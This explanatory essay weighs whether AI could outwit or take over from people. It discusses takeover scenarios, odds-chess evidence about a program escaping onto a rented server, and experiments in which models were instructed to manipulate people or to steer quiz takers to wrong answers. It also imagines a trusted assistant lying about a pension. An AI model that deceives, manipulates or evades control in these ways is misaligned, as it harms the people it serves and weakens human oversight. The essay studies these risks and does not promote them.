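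*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers who appeared within about a year, and whether those workers would be much use outside certain industries. But it still finds a takeover plausible and doubts that one would require so many copies.

Numbers matter for smaller harms as well. In a hypothetical fraud, a system with little skill but high throughput (it produces a great deal of text in a given time) writes to a million people and deceives 2 per cent of them, or 20,000. A far more skilful swindler has time for only 500 people and deceives 20 per cent of them, or 100.

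| | People contacted | Success rate | People deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy system | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 |
| Skilful swindler | 500 | 20% | 100 |

The swindler is ten times as persuasive, but the clumsy system deceives 200 times as many people. It would match the swindler's 100 victims even if it succeeded once in ten thousand attempts. An examiner who compared their skill in single conversations would wrongly rank the swindler as more dangerous.

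The calculation leaves out two things that can reverse the result. The first is how much harm each success does. If the swindler's 500 targets are all finance directors, his 100 victims may lose more money than the system's 20,000. The second is that a million messages are hard to hide. If an email provider noticed the pattern and blocked the system after 5,000 contacts, the system would also have deceived only 100 people. More attempts give defenders more chances to notice, so the value of a high volume depends on how quickly they do.

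### Whether intelligence brings power with it

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor accept that power matters but deny that people can keep it separate from intelligence for long. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario of rapid AI self-improvement, replied to them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Like the joke about supersized machines, the reply argues that a quantity that is hard to define can still matter when the differences are large enough. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that difference would make poor predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

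Mozart's case shows that intelligence matters, but not that it brings power. He could do many things that no tree shrew could, but he spent much of his life short of money, while much less gifted men governed Austria. The AI Futures Project mostly assumes that a large enough lead in intelligence would also bring power. Where it describes how this might happen, people play a large part. In its account, AI companies use their own systems first, with little regulation to slow them down, and politicians' staff and armies adopt the systems too. A superintelligent system could then help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

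It also points to how much access people have already given AI. In a survey it cites, 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures show who has tried AI, not how deeply an organisation depends on it. A doctor who dictates notes to a program counts as a user, but has not let the program treat patients. This is a fair criticism of the survey, but the worry remains because a few careless users with important jobs can matter more than millions of careful ones.

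The two sides also disagree about whether ordinary security would hold against a very intelligent opponent. The AI Futures Project cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password keeps out every attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing keeps out. Spy agencies know this, so they check their employees' loyalties as well as their computers. The project accepts that audits and access limits are useful while AI is near human level, but doubts that they would work for long after that.

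Mossad, however, has a state's money and staff as well as clever people. Because it has both intelligence and power, we cannot infer from the joke how well an opponent with intelligence alone would do.

### Chess without a queen

Odds chess provides some evidence about how well skill can make up for a lack of resources. The stronger player starts without one or more pieces and has to make up for this measured loss by playing better. For most of chess history, a master who lost to anyone while a rook ahead would have been embarrassed. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs a set of programs on the website Lichess that have made such defeats common. They use versions of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess engine, adapted to play from bad positions.

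In November 2025, 19 players at the Jerusalem chess club played these programs in a tournament with prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents ranged from good club players to an international master, the title below grandmaster. They had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played quickly on a home computer and handled up to a dozen games at once.

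Kaufman found that nobody had won with a Lichess accuracy score below 97 per cent, and that some players had lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something. The people who won simplified the position by swapping pieces until their extra material decided the game.

Leela did better in much shorter games. In blitz, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost a match to Leela by 14 to 2 with an extra knight and another by 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, although he had expected the bigger advantage to make more difference. With an extra queen, he drew a match of even faster games.

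In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win a 30-game blitz session against the chess engine Leela when it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games against grandmasters and international masters. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move. Two grandmasters still failed at that speed, but a third, Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won 20 to 14.

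The table gives rough estimates of how strong a person must be to score 50 per cent. The classical figures are Kaufman's estimates, and the blitz figures are Leela's performance ratings.

| What Leela gives up | Time for each player | Human rating for an even score |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | about 2600 (strong grandmaster) |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | about 2400 (international master) |
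| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | about 2900 (above any current player) |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | about 2600 |

These numbers come from the person who runs the programs, though the games are public. They show that a large lead in resources is not automatically safe, since strong players know that an extra rook should win and still lose. The results also give Davis and Cegłowski some support, because skill can make up for only a limited disadvantage. With a bigger handicap, weaker players can compete with Leela. More time also helps people a great deal. Kaufman put the difference between blitz and classical results at rook odds at about 600 rating points, compared with the usual estimate of 500 for the gap in people's play at the two speeds.

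The handicaps are small by the standards of real conflicts. Kaufman values a knight at about 3 pawns, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. On that basis, each side starts with pieces and pawns worth 37, not counting the king. Without its queen, Leela still has 29, or 78 per cent of its opponent's force. A program that had just escaped onto a rented server would have far less than 78 per cent of the resources of the governments looking for it. We can't extend the table that far, because a player with only a king can't win at chess, however skilled.

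But unlike a chess player, a machine can persuade people on the other side to help it, and companies may give it more power by giving it access to their systems. A bank that connects an AI system to its payments, for example, has given it power before any conflict begins.

The games also leave out the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor care about most, which is between an AI and people who have AI help. Kaufman would not pay the prize to anyone suspected of using a chess program, since a person with an extra queen and a program should win easily. If people had AI helpers as good as the AI they faced, their lead in resources would be much safer than these results suggest. Karnofsky worries that the helpers might side with the opposing AI.

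### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor draw two testable predictions from their view of human ability. They expect AI to surpass people dramatically, as it has in chess, at relatively few real mental tasks, and they name two at which they predict it will not. The exact wording matters because weaker and stronger versions of these predictions are easy to confuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those humans work in teams, and especially when the teams have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

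Their reason is that much of the error in such tasks is irreducible. Some events depend on chance to such an extent that nobody could predict them much better, and they think human performance is already close to that limit. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, shows what this means. A forecaster gives an event a probability between 0 and 1, and the score is the squared difference between that number and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If the best possible estimate from the available information is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the average score over many such events will be

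expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part is the irreducible error, and only the second part is the forecaster's fault. Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and expects a score of 0.21. A team that says 0.6 expects 0.22, so even a flawless machine could improve on it by only 0.01. But a team that says 0.4 expects 0.30, which the machine could improve on by 0.09.

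So the prediction depends on how close trained teams usually come to *p*. Nobody can observe this directly, and we learn there was room for improvement only when somebody does better.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It argues that an observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits as the limit. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and later came teams and better ways of combining their forecasts. Evolution did not select people for forecasting accuracy, so treating the best performance so far as the limit would be like assuming that nothing can move faster than the fastest human runner. The project makes the same argument about persuasion: someone who had met only the people of one village could not have imagined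 a persuader like Ronald Reagan. It concedes that forecasting may be closer to its limit than many other fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They said the reply had treated the limit they described as biological, when their whole argument was that human ability depends on tools. They also said they had never meant that the irreducible error was fixed, since better polls lead to better forecasts and AI itself may help people improve. They claimed that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from enormous amounts of computation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data.

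This makes their position more plausible but harder to test. If a team may use the AI it is competing against, it can copy the machine's forecasts, and the machine can never win by much. The prediction is informative only if the team's tools are simple. The limit also depends on what each side knows. A machine that reads every local newspaper in a country may have a better *p* to aim at than a team of ten people, even if both reason equally well. Narayanan and Kapoor might call that an advantage in data, but a government that wanted the best forecast would prefer the machine's either way.

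Only contests between machines and trained teams can settle the matter, and the September 2025 answer cites none. A fair contest would ask both sides the same questions on the same day, about events that have not yet happened, so that the machine could not have read the answers in its training data. The organisers would also have to decide in advance what counts as "meaningfully" better. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasting (giving probabilities that are regularly too high or too low).

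Even if the prediction about forecasting proves right, it covers only how accurate a machine's forecasts are, not how many it can make. A machine only as accurate as a good team could forecast ten thousand markets in a few hours. An investment fund that owned it might become very powerful even if the machine never made a more accurate forecast than the team.

On persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize self-interest. Many experiments ask people to change an opinion when they have nothing to lose by changing it. In one study they discuss, some tests asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly. Persuading someone to donate £20 is very different from persuading her to hand her savings to a thief, and this matters when judging experiments on AI persuasion.

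They also name impatience as a human failing that might need some allowance in the case of persuasion. But patience may be one of a machine's main advantages over a human swindler. A man running a romance fraud gets tired, while a program can answer a lonely pensioner at three in the morning, every night for a year. If the program succeeded because of its patience, an examiner might decide it had shown no superhuman skill at persuasion, but the pensioner would have lost just as much money.

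Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction compares AI with trained humans, and some of these, such as swindlers and cult recruiters, already talk people into acting against their own interests. An AI that never became more persuasive than they are would fulfil the prediction, but it could still do enormous harm if it worked on a million people at once. The weak form of the gullibility claim could therefore be true even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion.

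## How far AI systems can change people's minds

The gullibility claim and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion both depend on how easy it is to persuade people. Well before chatbots became common, psychologists and political scientists had found reasons to think it is hard.

### Why people may be hard to move

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much less gullible than writers since ancient Greece have assumed. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people have effective defences against harmful messages. He calls these defences epistemic vigilance. People compare a message with what they already believe, consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and judge the arguments. For example, a man who hears from a stranger that his bank is about to fail may know that the bank is large and profitable, wonder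 how the stranger found out, and notice that the stranger is selling gold.

*Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a page about Mercier's later book *Not Born Yesterday*, gives an evolutionary reason to expect such defences. If liars could easily exploit listeners, listeners would have done better to stop listening, and language could not have evolved. The LessWrong commenter points out that evolution made people good at persuading, but by this argument it should also have made them good at resisting persuasion.

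*Not Born Yesterday*, a New York Journal of Books review of Mercier's book, quotes him as saying that the defences let people accept most beneficial messages and reject most harmful ones, which allows for some mistakes. *Book Review*, on the blog Traditions of Conflict, agrees that people are discriminating but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The doubt is reasonable, since defences that generally work can still fail often.

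Political campaigns are a tougher test than psychology experiments, because they try to change people's choices while their opponents do the same. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and found that the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They then ran nine new experiments, which increased the statistical evidence about personal contact tenfold and also showed an average effect of zero.

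They found two rare exceptions. Campaigns could win voters over when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable people. Campaigns also had an effect if they contacted voters long before election day and measured the result immediately, but that effect faded.

The first exception shows that some people can be open to persuasion even when the average effect is zero. Working America, the organisation that carried out the nine new experiments, used early trials to find which voters were responding and then concentrated on them. According to Scholars Strategy Network (2017), this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition.

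### AI against expert persuaders

Despite this record, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that chatbots had large effects in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The title of the November 2026 revision limits the claim to text, an important restriction.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat of two to ten turns. Some chatted with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and the researchers did not tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The effect of persuasion is the difference between the groups' later ratings in percentage points (pp), adjusted for their initial ratings.

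The human persuaders in the first two experiments included 132 randomly chosen laypeople, 87 winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament and 56 debaters from world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, held about five practice conversations each and competed for £1,000 bonuses. For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers instructed the AI systems, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to rely on facts and evidence.

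In the first two experiments, AI moved people's ratings by an average of 13.9 percentage points. It beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points in the pooled estimate and by 6.0 points in the study that tested them. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. The 13.9-point average doesn't show how many people changed sides, because it could mean that everyone moved about 14 points or that a quarter of them moved 56 and the rest didn't move.

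The human persuaders within each group differed surprisingly little. The researchers estimated the standard deviation between individuals at about 0.7 percentage points, and they could not detect any variation among the elite debaters. No individual persuader did better than the AI. In chess, by contrast, Magnus Carlsen's rating is more than 2,000 points above a beginner's. If persuaders differ this little, a small improvement could take a machine from matching a typical debater to beating all of them. But a short chat may also be too brief to reveal differences in talent.

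The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors. Compared with the control group, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6p and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3p. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

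The firm's earlier donors had given about £36 each, so its canvassers can evidently raise far more than a few pence. In a text chat with an online survey participant, they can't use much of what they normally rely on, such as their voice and appearance. The result shows that AI is the better fundraiser in text chats, which matters for charities and swindlers who work by text message, but it doesn't show that AI would do better on a doorstep.

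### What happens at human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to find out why the AI was winning. In their second experiment, they gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The debaters still finished 4.1 percentage points behind the AI.

The researchers then made some of the AI systems write as briefly and as slowly as a debater.

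| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before a message | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 pp |
| AI at human speed | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 pp |

With no advantage in speed or length, the AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, but it was about as persuasive. These debaters were some of the best in the world and had received special training.

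Matching the lengths took some care, because the models did not reliably obey an instruction to write a certain number of words. Each day the researchers set a new target:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If the debaters averaged 51 words per message and the AI had averaged 61 over the first half of the conversations, the next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words. The AI's messages therefore matched the debaters' in average length, but not message by message.

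The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered people's ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After allowing for the number of claims, the researchers could not detect any further difference between humans and machines.

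This is strong evidence that throughput matters, but it doesn't show why. Each new claim may persuade people a little more, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also treat many arguments as a sign of a strong case. That is usually sensible with a human speaker, who has to know a subject well to produce 37 facts about it in 15 minutes, but a language model can produce that many on any subject and for either side.

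Some details of the experiment may have exaggerated the AI's advantage. The human persuaders could not paste in text or begin typing while they waited for a reply, a rule meant to keep them from using AI. A campaign worker with a folder of prepared answers would be much faster. But an earlier experiment suggests that speed does not explain all of the AI's advantage. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, showed 4,955 Americans messages written in advance by GPT-4 or by political consultants. GPT-4's ordinary messages did better by about 2 to 3 percentage points on average, even though nobody was waiting for a reply. Its advantage varied considerably between issues.

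The throughput finding supports the gullibility claim in one respect, because a large supply of relevant facts was enough for the machine to beat the experts, and it didn't need extraordinary insight into the person it was talking to. The finding also illustrates the yardstick claim. An examiner who compared single messages of the same length from the machine and a debater would rate the two as equals, but people outside the laboratory will encounter the machine at full speed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a debater who used AI to draft messages would be just as fast, which the experiments don't test.

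### How much of the change lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same positions a second time, a median of 10 months after their conversation.

| | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect on re-contact | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (too small to detect) | 5% |

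Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. By then, their conversations with the AI or the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

Other results suggest that most of the loss happens early. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month in an experiment with the older model GPT-4o. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month, only about 0.01 per cent would have remained after ten months, compared with the 14 per cent in the later study. The two studies used different models and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change is fairly durable.

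The part of the effect that lasted is also evidence that the original effect was real. People who had only said what the researchers seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep saying it for ten months.

The decay protects people from some dangers more than others. A campaign that changes a voter's mind in January gains little if she has changed it back by November. The campaign could talk to her again in October, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations build on one another or become less persuasive. A swindler may need only ten minutes, and if his victim transfers her savings during the conversation, changing her mind within a month won't help her.

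### Whether smarter models persuade better

Comparing weak and strong models is one way to test the forecast that future systems will easily outwit people. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK each talk to one of 19 language models, which varied greatly in size, about one of 707 political issues.

Bigger models were modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in size, measured by the computing power used in a model's initial training, added about 1.6 percentage points to the persuasive effect. Among models that had all received the same further training for conversation, the increase was 1.8 points. But the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among the finished products of companies such as OpenAI and xAI, which train their models further in different and mostly secret ways.

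That further training, called post-training, could matter more than size. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 pp more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the two were thought to be the same size. It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.59 pp, then getting the same 3.5 pp from size alone would take

10^(3.5 / 1.59) ≈ 160

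times as much computing power. An official who watched only the size of companies' training runs would have missed this improvement.

The researchers also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. Training them to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect. In the second method, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a separate scoring model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This made open models, which anyone can download and alter, 2.3 pp more persuasive on average. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 pp to 9 pp, which made it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o.

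This is some of the best evidence for the second step of the gullibility claim, that persuading people takes less ability than doing science. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a laptop and too weak to work as a researcher, yet it could noticeably change people's political views. However, the extra 3 percentage points depended on a stronger model, because the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o.

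Despite common fears, personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a person's opinions, age, party and other details, and trained some of these models to use the information. The average gain was 0.4 percentage points, and no method gained as much as 1 point. This fits the suggestion in *Levels of superpersuasion* that tailoring a message to each individual adds little. The result may not hold for an assistant that has read someone's letters for years, which would know far more about them than a questionnaire could reveal.

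Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better than telling it only to be persuasive (10.6 percentage points compared with 8.3). Some well-known techniques did worse than this second instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions and listens sympathetically, and moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Mercier argues that people respond to reasons, which would lead us to expect something like this.

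The reasons the models gave were often wrong. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start, and nearly 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate.

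The false claims do not seem to explain its success. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models pushed to produce more facts probably run out of accurate ones. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This is a problem for Mercier's optimism, because a plausibility check works only if the listener already knows something about the subject, and few people know offhand, for example, what share of the UK's electricity came from wind last year.

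These results show that a developer can improve a model's persuasiveness separately from its other skills, as in the contingent world that Epoch AI described, where skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at another. They don't show that intelligence is irrelevant to persuasion, because size is not the same as intelligence and post-training can make a model more capable in general as well as more persuasive. There is also no sign yet of a sudden jump in persuasiveness. The newer systems' effect of 13.9 pp in 2026 was no higher than the 15.9 pp estimated for the best combination a year earlier, although the issues and participants differed.

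### Manipulation with and without instructions

Most of this persuasion consisted of giving people information, true or false. In a 2026 Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues looked directly at manipulation. They tested the model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements.

The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the person to favour a riskier investment fund. In one version they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the other they instead told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A comparison group got no AI and turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead.

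An automated judge then searched the model's replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. The second figure measures the model's propensity to manipulate. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If the tactics occurred at random across replies, about 37 per cent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one without the instruction (1 − 0.912⁵), but they probably cluster in certain conversations.

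More manipulation did not reliably produce more success. On public policy, the AI changed more people's views than the cards did, but instructing it to manipulate them did not improve its results. On investments, the instruction helped on one measure, making people more confident in a view they already leaned towards. On health supplements, the instruction helped the AI change people's minds, but without it the AI was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

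The individual tactics also had mixed results. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a conversation was already going badly.

An inspector therefore can't judge how much harm a system does by counting its manipulative messages. Results from India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a reason for caution about experiments conducted only in Britain.

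The study could not show that anyone was harmed, because the funds and supplements were imaginary and no choice was clearly wrong. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing participants real harm would be indefensible.

### Steering people to the wrong answer

A quiz can avoid this problem because it has right answers, and people who get one wrong may lose only a little money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) asked people ten questions with two possible answers each and paid them for correct answers. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders could earn money by succeeding.

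People who worked alone answered 70.2 per cent of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.4 per cent when a human persuader argued for the wrong answer, and to 55.1 per cent when Claude did. Claude's deception therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as a human's. Claude was also better than humans at steering people to the right answer, but by a smaller margin.

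In a second experiment, with a partly different set of questions, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 reduced accuracy by 17.5 points. It was better than the human persuaders at deceiving people, but not significantly better at persuading them overall.

The quiz takers had some defence against wrong advice. They followed Claude's advice 88.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 45.7 per cent when it was wrong. They also became warier as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each further question, to about 4 by the tenth. Most of this decline came from questions on which Claude was arguing for the wrong answer.

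The sharpest drop in how often people followed Claude's advice came after they had seen through a deception. Those who stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one later followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for other participants. This is roughly what Mercier would predict, since people trusted a source less once it had proved unreliable. Oddly, they did not do the same with human persuaders. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the models repeated their rhetorical tricks more noticeably than people did.

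Another possible explanation for AI's advantage is a confident style. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders did, and this style was associated with success. But in the 2026 experiments on policy, AI systems used fewer such words than people did and still won. Claude's quiz chats were about five times as long as the human persuaders', so the amount of text may have helped in the quiz too, although the statistical evidence for that was weak.

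### Acting against one's own interest

These experiments come close to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but a full test would need trained human persuaders and an action that is really bad for the person who takes it.

| Study | Human persuaders | What people lost by going along |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), policy | elite debaters and professional canvassers | nothing |
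| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), donations | professional canvassers | part of £1, to a charity |
| Liu and colleagues | ordinary participants, paid for success | the payment for a correct answer |
| Akbulut and colleagues | none | in some tasks, part of a small bonus |

AI can now outperform trained humans at at least one kind of persuasion in text conversations. The donation result is the closest the two have come to a contest over money, but someone who gives 30p to Save the Children has not obviously acted against her own interest.

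People in the quiz did act against their interest, in that they wanted the payment and lost it by trusting the AI. They believed they were getting the answer right, but most victims of fraud also believe they are doing something sensible. The quiz did not compare the AI with expert human persuaders, and an experienced swindler might well mislead more people than a participant who typed about 14 words per question.

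The stakes were also tiny. People might check a claim much more carefully when it concerns their house rather than a quiz payment, and they have more time to ask someone else. But real swindlers can choose their victims, use threats and invent emergencies, which researchers are not allowed to do. So the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it remains open, though it looks less likely to be right than it did when they made it in 2025.

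### Outside the laboratory

The experiments also gave the AI people's attention, which campaigns struggle to get. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, and the typical policy conversation in 2026 lasted 14 minutes. If only one person in 50 would talk politics with a chatbot for that long without payment, an effect of 12.9 pp on each of them would come to about 0.26 pp across the whole population, and about 0.04 pp would remain after ten months. A field experiment could hardly distinguish that from the zero that Kalla and Broockman found.

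The two bodies of research also measured different things. Many voters in a general election have supported the same party for years, but they may never have thought about a particular transport policy until a researcher asked. We should expect their opinions on the policy to change more easily. Akbulut and colleagues mention experiments in the US, Canada and Poland in which AI influenced voters too, but these also took place without the distractions of a real campaign.

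Nobody argued for the other side in these conversations, either. In an election, both parties could use equally persuasive systems, and much of the effect might cancel out. The balance would then depend partly on which positions the companies supplying the systems let their models argue for. Fraud is different, because a swindler usually tries to make sure that the victim hears only one side. A relative who phones at the right moment may protect the victim better than the victim's own vigilance, but the experiments included nobody who could step in like this.

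Finally, the persuaders and their targets were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a friend or a family doctor may be more persuasive than any stranger, so AI may have no advantage over people the listener already trusts. However, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, suggests that people who treat an AI system as an assistant, colleague or romantic partner may come to trust it and defer to it. Such a system would not have to compete for attention, because its users would already be talking to it every day.

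The quiz didn't test how people would respond to a lie from an assistant they had learned to trust. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so people had plenty of chances to learn that it was unreliable. If people adjust their trust to a source's record, as Mercier says, they will trust an assistant a great deal after it has been right about train times and tax forms for two years. They would then put up very little resistance to its first lie, perhaps about where to move a pension.

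## Whether people notice that they are being influenced

A pensioner whose assistant has begun to mislead her can stop trusting it only if she notices the change. Supporters of the gullibility claim often assume that people don't notice such changes. People who knew they were being led would take precautions and complain to officials. If people don't know, an AI system could influence millions of them while each sincerely reported that it had no effect.

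A woman who reads a message about a pension fund may fail to notice that a machine wrote it, that it is meant to sell her the fund, or that her opinion of the fund has changed. She can notice any one of these without noticing the others, and most experiments test only one.

### The third-person effect

In 1983, W. Phillips Davison proposed the third-person effect, in which people think mass communication influences others more than it influences them. *Media Exposure and Third-Person Perception* (2021) reports that later studies found the effect with many kinds of message, in different cultures and by different methods. Moser, Paul and colleagues, in *The first-person effect*, also call it well documented. They contrast it with a proposed reverse effect, in which people might like to think that admirable messages, such as advertisements for charities, influence them more than others.

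The third-person effect is people's tendency to say that a message influences others more than it influences them. This doesn't show that they underestimate their own exposure, because they may instead overestimate the message's effect on others. Suppose an advertisement moves everyone's opinion by 5 points. People who say that it moved them by 1 point and others by 5 underestimate its effect on themselves. People who say 5 and 9 are right about themselves and overestimate its effect on others, but the gap is 4 points in both cases.

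In *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) asked 300 people in the UK and 302 in the US how far they agreed that they could identify false or misleading news themselves, that their friends and family could, and that people in general could. Answers ranged from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Who can identify false news | UK average | US average |
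|---|---|---|
| Myself | 5.14 | 5.13 |
| My friends and family | 4.18 | 4.17 |
| People in general | 3.47 | 3.27 |

Across their surveys, 77 per cent of people thought that others in general were more vulnerable than they were, and 18 per cent thought the opposite. The majority could be right, even though only half of a population can be less vulnerable than the person in the middle, because a few very gullible people can raise the average a lot. If one person in a hamlet of ten loses £10,000 to fraud and the others lose nothing, the average loss is £1,000, and nine of the ten are right to say that they lose less than average. Altay and Acerbi also accept that some of their participants were probably right about themselves.

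### The bias blind spot

Research on biases in general provides better evidence that people misjudge themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias, on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

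Because Stanford students might reasonably think that they reason better than most people, the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, with students rating themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85. For four of the eight biases, the gap was too small to be statistically reliable. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport again found that people considered themselves less biased than those around them.

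The students, however, rated themselves no less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task would take. People usually know when they are putting something off, and they find out about a bad estimate when the deadline passes. But a man who unfairly blames his boss for a poor review may never learn that he was unfair.

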